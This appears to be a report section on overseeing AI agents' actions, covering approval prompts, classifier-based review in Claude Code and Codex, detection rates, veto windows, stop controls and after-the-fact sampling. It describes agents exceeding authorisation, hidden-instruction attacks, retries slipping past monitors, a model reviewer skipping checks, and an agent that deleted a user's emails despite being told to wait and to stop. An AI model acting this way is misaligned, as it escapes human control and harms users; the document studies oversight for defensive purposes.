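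Time pressure can undermine even a reviewer who has all of these protections. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with only a few seconds to react may be unable to learn what they need to know, and in extreme cases may not press the button in time. The shop should let the owner hold the retry change until she has checked the reference numbers, and it should treat silence as a refusal. If she is asleep, the request should go to a deputy who also knows the service, rather than to whoever is online.

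A manager may have good reason to overrule her, perhaps because failed payments are losing the shop more money than the double charges would. He should have to read her explanation before approving the change under his own name. If he can keep asking her to reconsider until she gives in, the log will list her as the approver.

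## Can an AI model do part of the reviewing?

The owner of the payment service doesn't have time to examine every change an agent proposes, so the shop might give some of the reviewing to another AI model. That model could allow or refuse each action in her place. It could filter the actions, passing only suspicious ones to her for a decision. Or it could find evidence for her, while she still decides on every action.

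A model that filters actions for a human reviewer can stop fewer harmful actions than either would alone. Suppose a model recognises 90% of harmful actions, and the owner refuses half of the harmful actions she sees. The model would stop 90% if it decided alone, and the owner would stop 50% if she reviewed everything. If the model instead passes only the actions it flags to her, she refuses half of that 90%, and together they stop 45%. Filtering stops more harmful actions than having her review everything only if seeing fewer requests makes her more careful. In the simulated day that Yan studied, a model passed all seven unrequested actions on to participants, who approved 46.1% of them.

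### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode mostly decides in place of the user. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic describes three routes that an action can take:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that match a user's narrow allow rules. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
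2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier is itself a Claude model and works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step before deciding. On 10,000 actions from the everyday work of Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few actions, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

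A company could replace the second stage with a person who decides on whatever the quick stage flags. She would see only about 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions, but she would have to refuse 89% of the dangerous ones she saw just to match the classifier. Even with the best display that Hossain and colleagues tested, people refused only 76% of unsafe requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier towards approving an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, where an attacker's instructions usually enter. When Anthropic included both, the classifier got worse at catching unauthorised actions.

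But the classifier can't check facts. In the deletion example, it would receive a request to delete customers inactive for seven years and a command that appears to do that. It wouldn't receive a list of recent telephone orders, even if the agent had just read one. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

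The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or switching off logs. It also considers whether the user clearly asked for the action. But Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even on request. Users who want to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves, and organisations can add other absolute refusals. These refusals are not guaranteed, and the version that Anthropic described in its engineering post missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

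When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the session if there is no user to ask. The limit matters because an agent can retry, and with a 17% miss rate, the classifier would stop three independent attempts in a row only 57% of the time.

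### What the testers and the classifier each caught

In the study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic also ran the classifier on the dangerous command that each tester received. Its published counts give the following results:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

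The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. If either the classifier or the tester could have refused, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so 1,053 people reading every prompt would have added six refusals. If the classifier had only flagged commands for the testers to decide on, the testers would have stopped 137 (13.0%), slightly fewer than they did alone. That assumes they would have treated a flagged command like any other, though they might have read it more carefully.

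If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They caught six, and a shortfall that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. People tended to miss the commands that the classifier missed. The same kind of overlap makes a second human reviewer less useful.

An attentive expert might add more than this. If she caught half of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, detection would rise to 94.5%. She might well do that on a system she knows, because she has information that the classifier never receives. But nothing marks those 116 commands, so she would have to read every request the classifier allows, including the harmless ones. That is worthwhile only where a mistake would do serious harm, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

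### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

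Users chose their own mode, so the comparison wasn't randomised. Some people may have kept manual approval because they were working on important systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. On the other hand, auto mode sessions may run longer and so have more opportunities to go wrong.

A difference in how often sessions are flagged could also produce this result by itself. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm in both modes, and the safety systems flag all of them. If they flag 160 sessions per 10,000 under manual approval and 420 under auto mode, then 6.3% of flagged sessions are harmful under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode, even though the modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it is much weaker evidence.

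### Codex and Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox. By default, the agent can edit files and run local commands in a set folder, but it must ask before doing anything outside those limits, such as using the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the Auto-review setting keeps these limits but has a second agent answer the requests. As of May 2026, the documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer.

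*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reviewing agent checks Codex's actions inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

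An approval rate of 99% is no more informative for a model reviewer than for a human one, so OpenAI also tested its reviewer on artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of those in three categories of attack through hidden instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their own testers still misled it. They also say it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

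Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 attacks that used hidden instructions, with ten attempts at each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the models themselves. With no permission checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's. OpenAI's sandbox and reviewer together therefore seem to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

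### What independent tests have found

Independent researchers have found much lower detection on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had permitted, partly because it allows some kinds of action without consulting the classifier, and these made up more than a third of the 253.

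The classifier also performed poorly on the 160 actions that did reach it. It blocked 29.7% of those that went too far and 31.9% of those that didn't, so it did no better than refusing three in ten at random. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks were deliberately ambiguous and that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since they published in April 2026. Their results are still a good reason to give an agent precise instructions, because a reviewer can't enforce unstated limits.

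| System and test | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 89% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, unauthorised actions from real sessions (Anthropic) | 83% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 30% of those the classifier judged | 32% |
| Auto-review, artificial cases of overstepping (Trębacz and colleagues) | 90% | About 1% of real requests refused, some perhaps rightly |

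False refusals reduce safety as well as convenience. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which examines whether automated reviewers respect a user's authorisation, warns that people may switch off a reviewer that repeatedly refuses actions it should allow.

Like people, models judge better when they have evidence of what a command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval. The figure fell to 6.9% when each of the same agent's commands was first run in an isolated copy of the project and a model reviewed the command with a record of its effects.

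Such evidence also reduces needless refusals. In a related test, a model given the whole conversation but not the observed effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the observed effects, it blocked 1.0%.

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so they tested its design rather than the product Anthropic sells. They also designed the winning system and the tasks, and none of the hidden tools checked whether it was running in a copy. The method doesn't work for actions that have effects outside the copy, such as sending an email or making a payment.

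### Helping a person judge

Courts provide the best recent evidence on AI assistance, because checking a court file is similar to checking an agent's request. In a default judgment, a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. The Los Angeles Superior Court's attorneys have about four minutes per debt case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 default judgments the court had granted, in which 4% of cases had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely.

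They then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and quoted the passages that supported it. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate (5.3 percentage points) and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. They caught 17 of 18 cases in which the plaintiff had asked for too much money, compared with 11 of 18 without help. They wrongly rejected 18% of valid cases for supposed minor errors, compared with 31% without help.

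The checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested relied on the agent's own reasoning, whereas the court assistant's software found each quotation in the original documents before using it. This is one likely reason the assistant helped more. An approval screen could likewise quote the relevant lines of the file that the agent wants to send.

Students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but still followed some. They also added little to the assistant's accuracy. On six of the seven requirements they did one to three percentage points better than the assistant would have done alone, and on the seventh they did two points worse. Worledge and colleagues didn't find the overall advantage statistically significant.

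### Model reviewers that don't check

Models don't tire as people do. In the tester study, the classifier's detection rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But a model that can check may decide that checking isn't worth it.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short briefs containing nine figures from companies' financial reports. The model could look up any figure, but its instructions valued each lookup at three minutes and each missed error at ten hours. In one part of the experiment, 12 of 40 briefs contained a wrong figure. The model caught all 12 when Lijo told it the true error rate of 30%. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed nine of the 12 errors.

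The model was following its instructions sensibly, because nine lookups would take 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing ten hours is an expected loss of only 18 minutes. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. Warning it to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified but checked nothing.

The experiment used one model and fairly few briefs, and none of them involved an agent's actions. But it suggests that a company shouldn't tell a model reviewer that the agent is reliable, since that claim may be wrong or go out of date when the agent changes. When Lijo told the model nothing about the error rate, it checked every figure in 20 briefs. For an important action, it would be safer still to have ordinary software run the essential checks whatever the model decides.

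### Does a model reviewer count as human oversight?

Review by an AI model can arguably count as human oversight because people still write the rules, can stop the agent, and take over after repeated refusals. If oversight is meant to prevent harm, the classifier did that far better than the testers. Letting it handle routine decisions could also leave people more time for the few that need their knowledge.

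But no person approves the individual action. In Baum and Laux's terms, a user who watches an agent in auto mode is on the loop, and one who is asleep is out of the loop. OpenAI's title describes Auto-review as working "without synchronous human oversight". Under the EU AI Act, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system. A classifier couldn't replace them, but it could help them, because the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action.

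A model reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots. The agent that proposed charging cards again after five seconds may have learned from a lot of code in which retrying is harmless. A reviewer trained on much of the same code could easily assume that retrying is harmless here too. Using another company's model might reduce the overlap, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how often its reviewer and its agent make the same mistake. Human reviewers have shared blind spots too, but they can ask a colleague in another department.

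Accountability is harder to replace, because a company can't discipline a classifier or expect it to compensate a customer. But automated review removes the misleading signature of an employee who couldn't properly assess the change, so responsibility falls more clearly on whoever chose the classifier, wrote its rules and decided which actions it could approve alone. The shop should name that person before it starts using the classifier and give her the authority to turn it off.

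## Should review come before, during or after the action?

A company can place human review at six points: when somebody writes standing rules, when the agent presents a plan, before each action, during a veto window, while the agent works, or after it finishes. Earlier review can prevent more harm, but the reviewer knows less about what the agent will do. Somebody who writes rules in January knows only that the agent may delete customer records. When the agent requests a deletion in October, the administrator can read the `last_login` condition while every record still exists. A week after the deletion, complaints from telephone customers make the mistake obvious, but she can only try to restore a backup.

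| Moment | What the reviewer can know | What she can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | The kind of action, but not the case | Every action the rule covers |
| Plan approval | The goal, the method and the main steps | Whatever would follow from a bad plan |
| Action approval | The exact request, plus any evidence on the display | This action and later ones |
| Veto window | The same, if she looks in time | The same, if she looks in time |
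| Live monitoring with a stop control | What the agent has done so far | The remaining actions |
| Review afterwards | The whole run and some of its effects | A repeat, and any harm that people can still undo |

Software developers already combine oversight before, during and after the agent acts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* sorts their oversight into four forms by timing: setting limits, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents at work, 52.3% said they check the result at the end, and 50.5% said they set limits beforehand. About 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Most (70.1%) said they pay more attention when the work is important or risky. These habits are self-reported, and a deadline can change them. One interviewee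 described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the agent's work, and shipping it once it passed a test.

### Levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale of such arrangements in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer does everything and ignores the person. In the version that researchers usually quote, the levels that matter most for agents are these:

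- **Level 5:** the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- **Level 6:** the computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
- **Level 7:** the computer acts, then always informs the person.
- **Level 8:** the computer acts, and informs the person only if she asks.
- **Level 9:** the computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.

An approval gate is level 5 and a veto window is level 6. Live monitoring is roughly level 7. Review after the action can be level 7, 8 or 9, depending on how the reviewer gets her information. It is level 8 if she opens a log only after a complaint, and close to level 9 if she reads only a summary written by the agent, because the agent selected what to include.

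The scale applies to individual decisions, so the same agent can act at several levels. Deletions are at level 5 if the standing rule for them is "ask", and at level 7 or above if it is "allow". When an agent needs approval for a plan, the decision on the plan is at level 5, and every step the agent then takes without asking is at a higher level.

Aviation researchers use a simpler division, which falls between levels 5 and 6. Under management by consent, the automation acts only after the pilot agrees, while under management by exception it acts unless the pilot intervenes. For example, if a new route arrives in the aircraft's computer under management by consent, the aircraft keeps to the old route until the pilot accepts the new one. This is the same distinction as Baum and Laux's gate and switch.

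Some researchers would have people exercise control before and after an agent acts, but not during the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) divides an agent's run into specification, action and inspection, and describes a form of oversight that places human control in the first and last phases, because constant monitoring in between defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. This works for harm that somebody foresaw or can undo, but not for an irreversible action that nobody thought to forbid. It also depends on people writing rules clear enough to determine what the agent may do.

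### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Yan's simulated day, in which seven of the 18 actions went beyond the user's request, tested whether they do. The 113 participants worked under one of three permission designs:

- **Per-action approval:** 34 people decided on every action.
- **Model review:** 44 people decided on the ten actions that a model passed on to them, including all seven unrequested ones.
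- **Standing rules:** 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories before the day began. The categories were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside them and ran automatically.

| | Per-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
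| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time on decisions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time they saved was not statistically significant.

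The rules did badly mainly because they left most decisions to later prompts. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Across the group, the agent attempted 245 unrequested actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them, "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 led to prompts. Participants approved 133 of those, which accounted for most of the 148 unrequested actions that ran.

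The experiment is therefore weak evidence against firm rules. People with standing rules approved 66.8% of the prompts they saw, compared with 40.3% in the per-action group. If they had refused each kind of prompt as often as the per-action group did, the standing-rules design would have blocked about 61% of the unrequested actions, roughly the same share as per-action approval.

The reason for the gap isn't clear. Part of it may arise because people who most disliked a category could choose "never" and receive no prompts about it, which would leave a more permissive group answering the rest. That can't explain the whole gap, because the 39.6% in the table includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules also made people feel protected already. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, and they felt about equally in control under all three designs.

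Participants didn't always stick to their earlier preferences either. Before the simulation, they judged two examples in each category. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an action that later came up as a prompt, and in 24 of those cases the same participant approved it. No task in the simulation required private information, so participants could have ruled it out in advance without blocking any task, yet only 10 of 35 chose "never". They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and in real life a ban on reading private messages might well get in the way.

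The result has several limits. It comes from one scripted session of about 11 minutes, with no real money or data at stake. The three designs differed in more than who wrote the rules, and four categories may have been too broad for a simple yes or no. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. Among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, the difference from per-action approval was 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules.

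In practice, a standing rule can prevent only the actions that the software recognises as covered by it. The simulation avoided this problem because Yan had assigned each action to the right category by hand. In a separate test, a model sorted tools into categories from their descriptions. A "never" rule based on its answers would have let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

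Narrower rules might be easier to commit to. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals for one recipient and offer to stop requiring approval for messages to that person, while still requiring it for new recipients.

### Why people reject plans more often than actions

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that users examine plans more closely.

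People may well catch more when they review plans, but the gap in rejection rates may reflect preferences about the work more than concern for safety. A plan is the user's first chance to see how the agent has understood her task. She may reject it because it uses a library she dislikes, changes too many files, or leaves out a feature. She is less likely to have a preference about a request to run the tests. One task can also produce several rejections. If she sends back two drafts and accepts the third, she has rejected 67% of the plans, even if she never thought about safety. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans or how many of the rejected plans contained something harmful. It could test whether people catch more at this stage by planting a dangerous step in some plans, as it did with permission prompts.

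Plan approval works well for catching faults in the agent's method. A plan might include the line "Charge the card again if the bank doesn't answer within five seconds," and a payments expert could object before the agent wrote any code. If she reviewed only the finished change, she would have to work out that rule from the code.

Approving a plan in advance can't catch errors that only appear in the details. Zhu and Cai point out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't see a wrong argument in a later tool call. "Delete customers who have been inactive for seven years" is a reasonable plan, and the administrator would learn about `last_login` only from the command. Plan approval also can't cover what the agent hasn't read yet. In the invoice case, the attacker's instructions were in a vendor's note that the agent opened during the task, after the user would have approved a harmless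 plan.

The agent may also depart from the plan it proposed. Software could hold any action that the plan doesn't cover, but it would need another model to judge whether a command fits a sentence in the plan, and that model would also make mistakes.

### Checking actions without stopping all the work

When a reviewer must approve each action, she sees the exact request while she can still prevent the action. But she tires as prompts pile up, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes human approval of every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions.

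One compromise is to stop the agent at a few chosen points. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. When a result was wrong, people typically went through the history from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there. If a 30-step task goes wrong at step 5, the agent has to redo 26 steps when the user checks only at the end, but six when she also checks after step 10.

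Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model for placing checks so as to minimise expected total time, given the trade-off between time spent checking and time spent redoing work. They then had 48 people supervise agents both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.54% less time on average with intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

The study measured time and preference but not harm. Its participants could fix mistakes by having the agent repeat some steps, which wouldn't undo an action such as sending an email. The best spacing between checks also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. The paper cites success rates mostly between 30% and 60% on long tasks for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

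Approval also causes less delay if the agent keeps working while it waits. Nannini and colleagues recommend that the software trace which planned actions depend on a held action and suspend only those. Suppose an agent is closing a company's monthly accounts in twelve steps of one minute each, and the third step is a payment that needs approval. Two later steps depend on the payment, entering it in the ledger and sending the supplier a confirmation. The agent can spend seven minutes on the other seven steps while it waits for approval.

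| | Reviewer answers after 30 minutes | Reviewer answers after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops completely | 42 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Agent continues with the seven independent steps | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |

If the reviewer answers quickly, the review causes no delay, because the agent is still busy with other work when the answer arrives. If she takes longer, overlapping the review with that work saves only the seven minutes the agent can spend on it. The greater benefit may be that she can read carefully without holding up everything else. Nannini and colleagues worry that organisations will review less if oversight becomes a bottleneck.

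It is hard to tell which steps depend on an action held for review. Nannini and colleagues would suspend only the steps that need data from the held action, but steps can depend on it in other ways. If the reviewer refuses a payment because the supplier looks fraudulent, the agent may already have emailed that supplier an order for next month in a step that needed no data from the payment. Nannini and colleagues also want the software to re-evaluate the dependent steps once the reviewer answers, because conditions may have changed during the wait.

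A refusal at this point may also leave it unclear what the agent is still allowed to do. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The study suggests that approval prompts should let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. For example, telling the agent not to read a password file leaves it free to obtain the password in some other way, unless the person also rules out anything that needs the password.

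### What silence should mean

A veto window lets an action go ahead if nobody objects in time. This avoids the delay that an absent reviewer causes, but gives up much of the protection. In an example from *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for building legal requirements into agent software, the software instead waits up to 600 seconds for a procurement manager and refuses the action if nobody answers.

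Suppose a reviewer answers 70% of requests in time, and among those she refuses 60% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. If unanswered requests go ahead, 42% of all harmful actions and 3.5% of harmless ones are stopped. If unanswered requests are blocked, those figures rise to 72% and 33.5%. The stricter default adds 30 percentage points to both because it stops the unanswered requests without anyone judging them. It is therefore worth using where a wrong action does far more harm than a late one. For example, a blocked purchase can usually go ahead the next morning, once she has read the request.

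Yan proposes a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user could cancel, with the option of undoing the action afterwards. A veto window seems sensible here, because a user who misses it can still undo the action. It would be a poor choice for a bank transfer. An attacker who can influence when the agent acts could also make the window fall in the middle of the night.

### An agent that didn't stop

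In 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted messages from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to wait for her approval and then to stop. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she had asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

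The agent moved hundreds of emails in Yue's real inbox to the trash or the archive. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* quotes its proposal to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except for a list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on and killed its processes.

Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary lost her instruction. That would be the failure Chen measured in the experiments on compacted rules, but it may not be the only cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but might have missed something. The agent later told her that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. This is poor evidence of what happened,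 because a model can produce a plausible confession from the complaint alone.

Compaction also doesn't explain why her new orders had no effect. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she twice ordered OpenClaw to stop, in different words. Readers told her that it has a built-in command that halts it when the user sends only the word "stop". If they were right, the program may have passed her longer messages to the model as ordinary conversation.

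A stop control, like an approval gate, should work without the model's cooperation. It can end the agent's processes and cancel its credentials, so that a copy running elsewhere can't continue either. The person watching the agent also needs to be able to reach the control from wherever she is.

Even a stop button that works instantly can't undo what the agent did before the reviewer pressed it. If an agent deletes five messages a second and the reviewer takes 20 seconds to notice and react, 100 messages are gone. If it deletes everything with one bulk request, the button is no use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises this as a general objection to live oversight, since agents can work at a speed and scale that people can't follow, particularly when several agents interact. Even when people can follow an agent, somebody has to keep watching it. Six of the eight participants in Zhou and colleagues'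 first study said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control. One said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that this is the only place where the Act requires designers to build in a way to halt. The safe state matters because stopping halfway can do damage. If an agent archives old customer records by copying each one and then deleting the original, a stop between the two steps leaves a harmless duplicate. If it deletes the original first and then writes the copy from memory, the same stop loses the record.

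*The Law of Stop* also argues that it may sometimes be safest for a machine to stop itself first and then call a person. Claude Code's auto mode does something similar when it returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row. With this approach, nobody has to watch constantly, but it depends on the software detecting that something is wrong.

### How much a sample can catch

A reviewer who looks at the work afterwards can take her time, and she may see effects that no prompt could have shown her. She can also check only some of the actions. Suppose she picks a share s of them at random and recognises a share d of the harmful ones she looks at. The chance that she catches something follows in four steps:

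1. She catches any particular harmful action with probability s·d, because it has to be in her sample and she has to recognise it.
2. She misses it with probability 1 − s·d.
3. If there are h harmful actions and her misses are independent, she misses all of them with probability (1 − s·d)^h.
4. She therefore catches at least one with probability **1 − (1 − s·d)^h**.

If she samples a tenth of the actions and recognises 60% of the harmful ones (s = 0.1, d = 0.6), the results are as follows.

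| Harmful actions (h) | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 20 | 71% |
| 50 | 95% |

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each action can check a tenth of 1,000 actions in 33 minutes, whereas checking them all would take five and a half hours. Checking a tenth gives her a good chance of finding a recurring fault, such as charging customers twice, but little chance of finding a single disastrous action.

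The 71% is the chance that she notices there is a problem. On average she finds only 1.2 of the twenty harmful actions, so once she finds the first double charge, she has to search for the others. If she only refunds that one customer, q, the chance of later detection, is at most 0.06. She may also catch the problem late. On average, the agent will have taken about 17 harmful actions by the time she catches one. At one a day, that takes about 17 days, which is longer than some companies keep their backups.

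The calculation overstates her chance of catching a harmful action if all the harmful actions come from the same fault, because she might then recognise either every case in her sample or none of them. If she has a 60% chance of understanding the fault, her chance of catching at least one of the twenty falls from 71% to 53%, and it never exceeds 60%, however many harmful actions there are. A second reviewer with different knowledge would help more here than a larger sample.

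Nannini and colleagues conclude that actions such as emailing an outsider, moving money or changing a live database need more than review afterwards if the remaining risk is unacceptable. They read the EU AI Act as requiring the provider's risk assessment to establish where approval beforehand is necessary.

### Reports that point to the evidence

A reviewer who looks only at the finished product can miss what the agent did on the way. Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking outputs doesn't reliably catch AI systems' errors. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) deliberately created 500 such errors for *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. Each was a small change to a working program that contradicted the program's documentation but still passed the existing tests. One change made a program that scored answers by exact match accept answers with a similar meaning, so its scores no longer measured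 the same thing.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records or audit logs, but 42.1% said they sometimes skip or shorten their review of an agent's reasoning because of too little time, tiredness or too much information. A complete log would contain the evidence, but it won't help these respondents unless something directs them to the parts that matter.

Sun and colleagues propose a method for producing such a guide. Ordinary code first divides the record of a run into pieces, keeping the original text and location of each. It groups the pieces into activities, each made up of a user request, the agent's actions and its reply, and arranges the activities by task. A model then reads the result, lists the decisions the user ought to verify, and cites the pieces that support each one. The user can check a claim such as "the agent deleted saved data during cleanup"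 against the command itself.

They tested eight models on the programs with planted changes, on programs with incomplete instructions, and on 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to one of the agent's decisions. The models saw only the part of each session before the objection. The method improved most scores compared with reading the raw record. In the real sessions, it raised seven of the eight models' scores for identifying the decision the user had objected to, but the best score was only 0.52 out of 1. A user who relied on such a report would miss many decisions that she might want to reverse.

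The targets in the real sessions also came from users' objections, so the test misses harmful decisions that nobody noticed. It measured how well models find decisions, and only five case studies covered the method's use in real research tasks. An experiment with human reviewers would need to test whether people who receive these reports catch more harm than people who read the log or the agent's own summary.

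## What makes an action reversible, and how much oversight does that save?

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards does little good unless somebody can still put a mistake right. The Model Context Protocol lets developers flag a tool as destructive or not, but a yes-or-no label leaves out most of what a reviewer needs to know. Five questions give a better picture:

1. Can anyone restore the earlier state?
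2. Who can restore it?
3. What will that cost in money, work or lost data?
4. How long do they have?
5. Has the action already affected anyone outside?

| Action | Restorable? | By whom? | At what cost? | Within what time? | Outsiders affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a file that has a saved earlier version | Yes | The user | Seconds of work | While the saved version exists | Usually not |
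| Deleting a database that has separate backups | Yes, up to the last backup | An administrator | Hours of work, and any changes since the backup | Until the backup expires | Customers, while the service is down |
| Deleting a database and its only backups | Only if the hosting company has a copy | The hosting company | Days of work, perhaps all the data | Unknown | Customers, perhaps permanently |
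| Sending an email | No | Nobody, though the sender can write a correction | Embarrassment or worse | Until the message leaves | Yes |
| Paying a supplier | Partly, through a refund | The supplier or a bank | Fees, delay, perhaps a dispute | Hours to weeks | Yes |
| Disclosing a password | No, though the owner can replace it | The owner | Whatever an intruder has already taken | Before anyone uses it | Yes |

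In the formula for residual harm, most of these answers determine r, the recoverable share, while the time limit mainly affects q, the chance of later detection.

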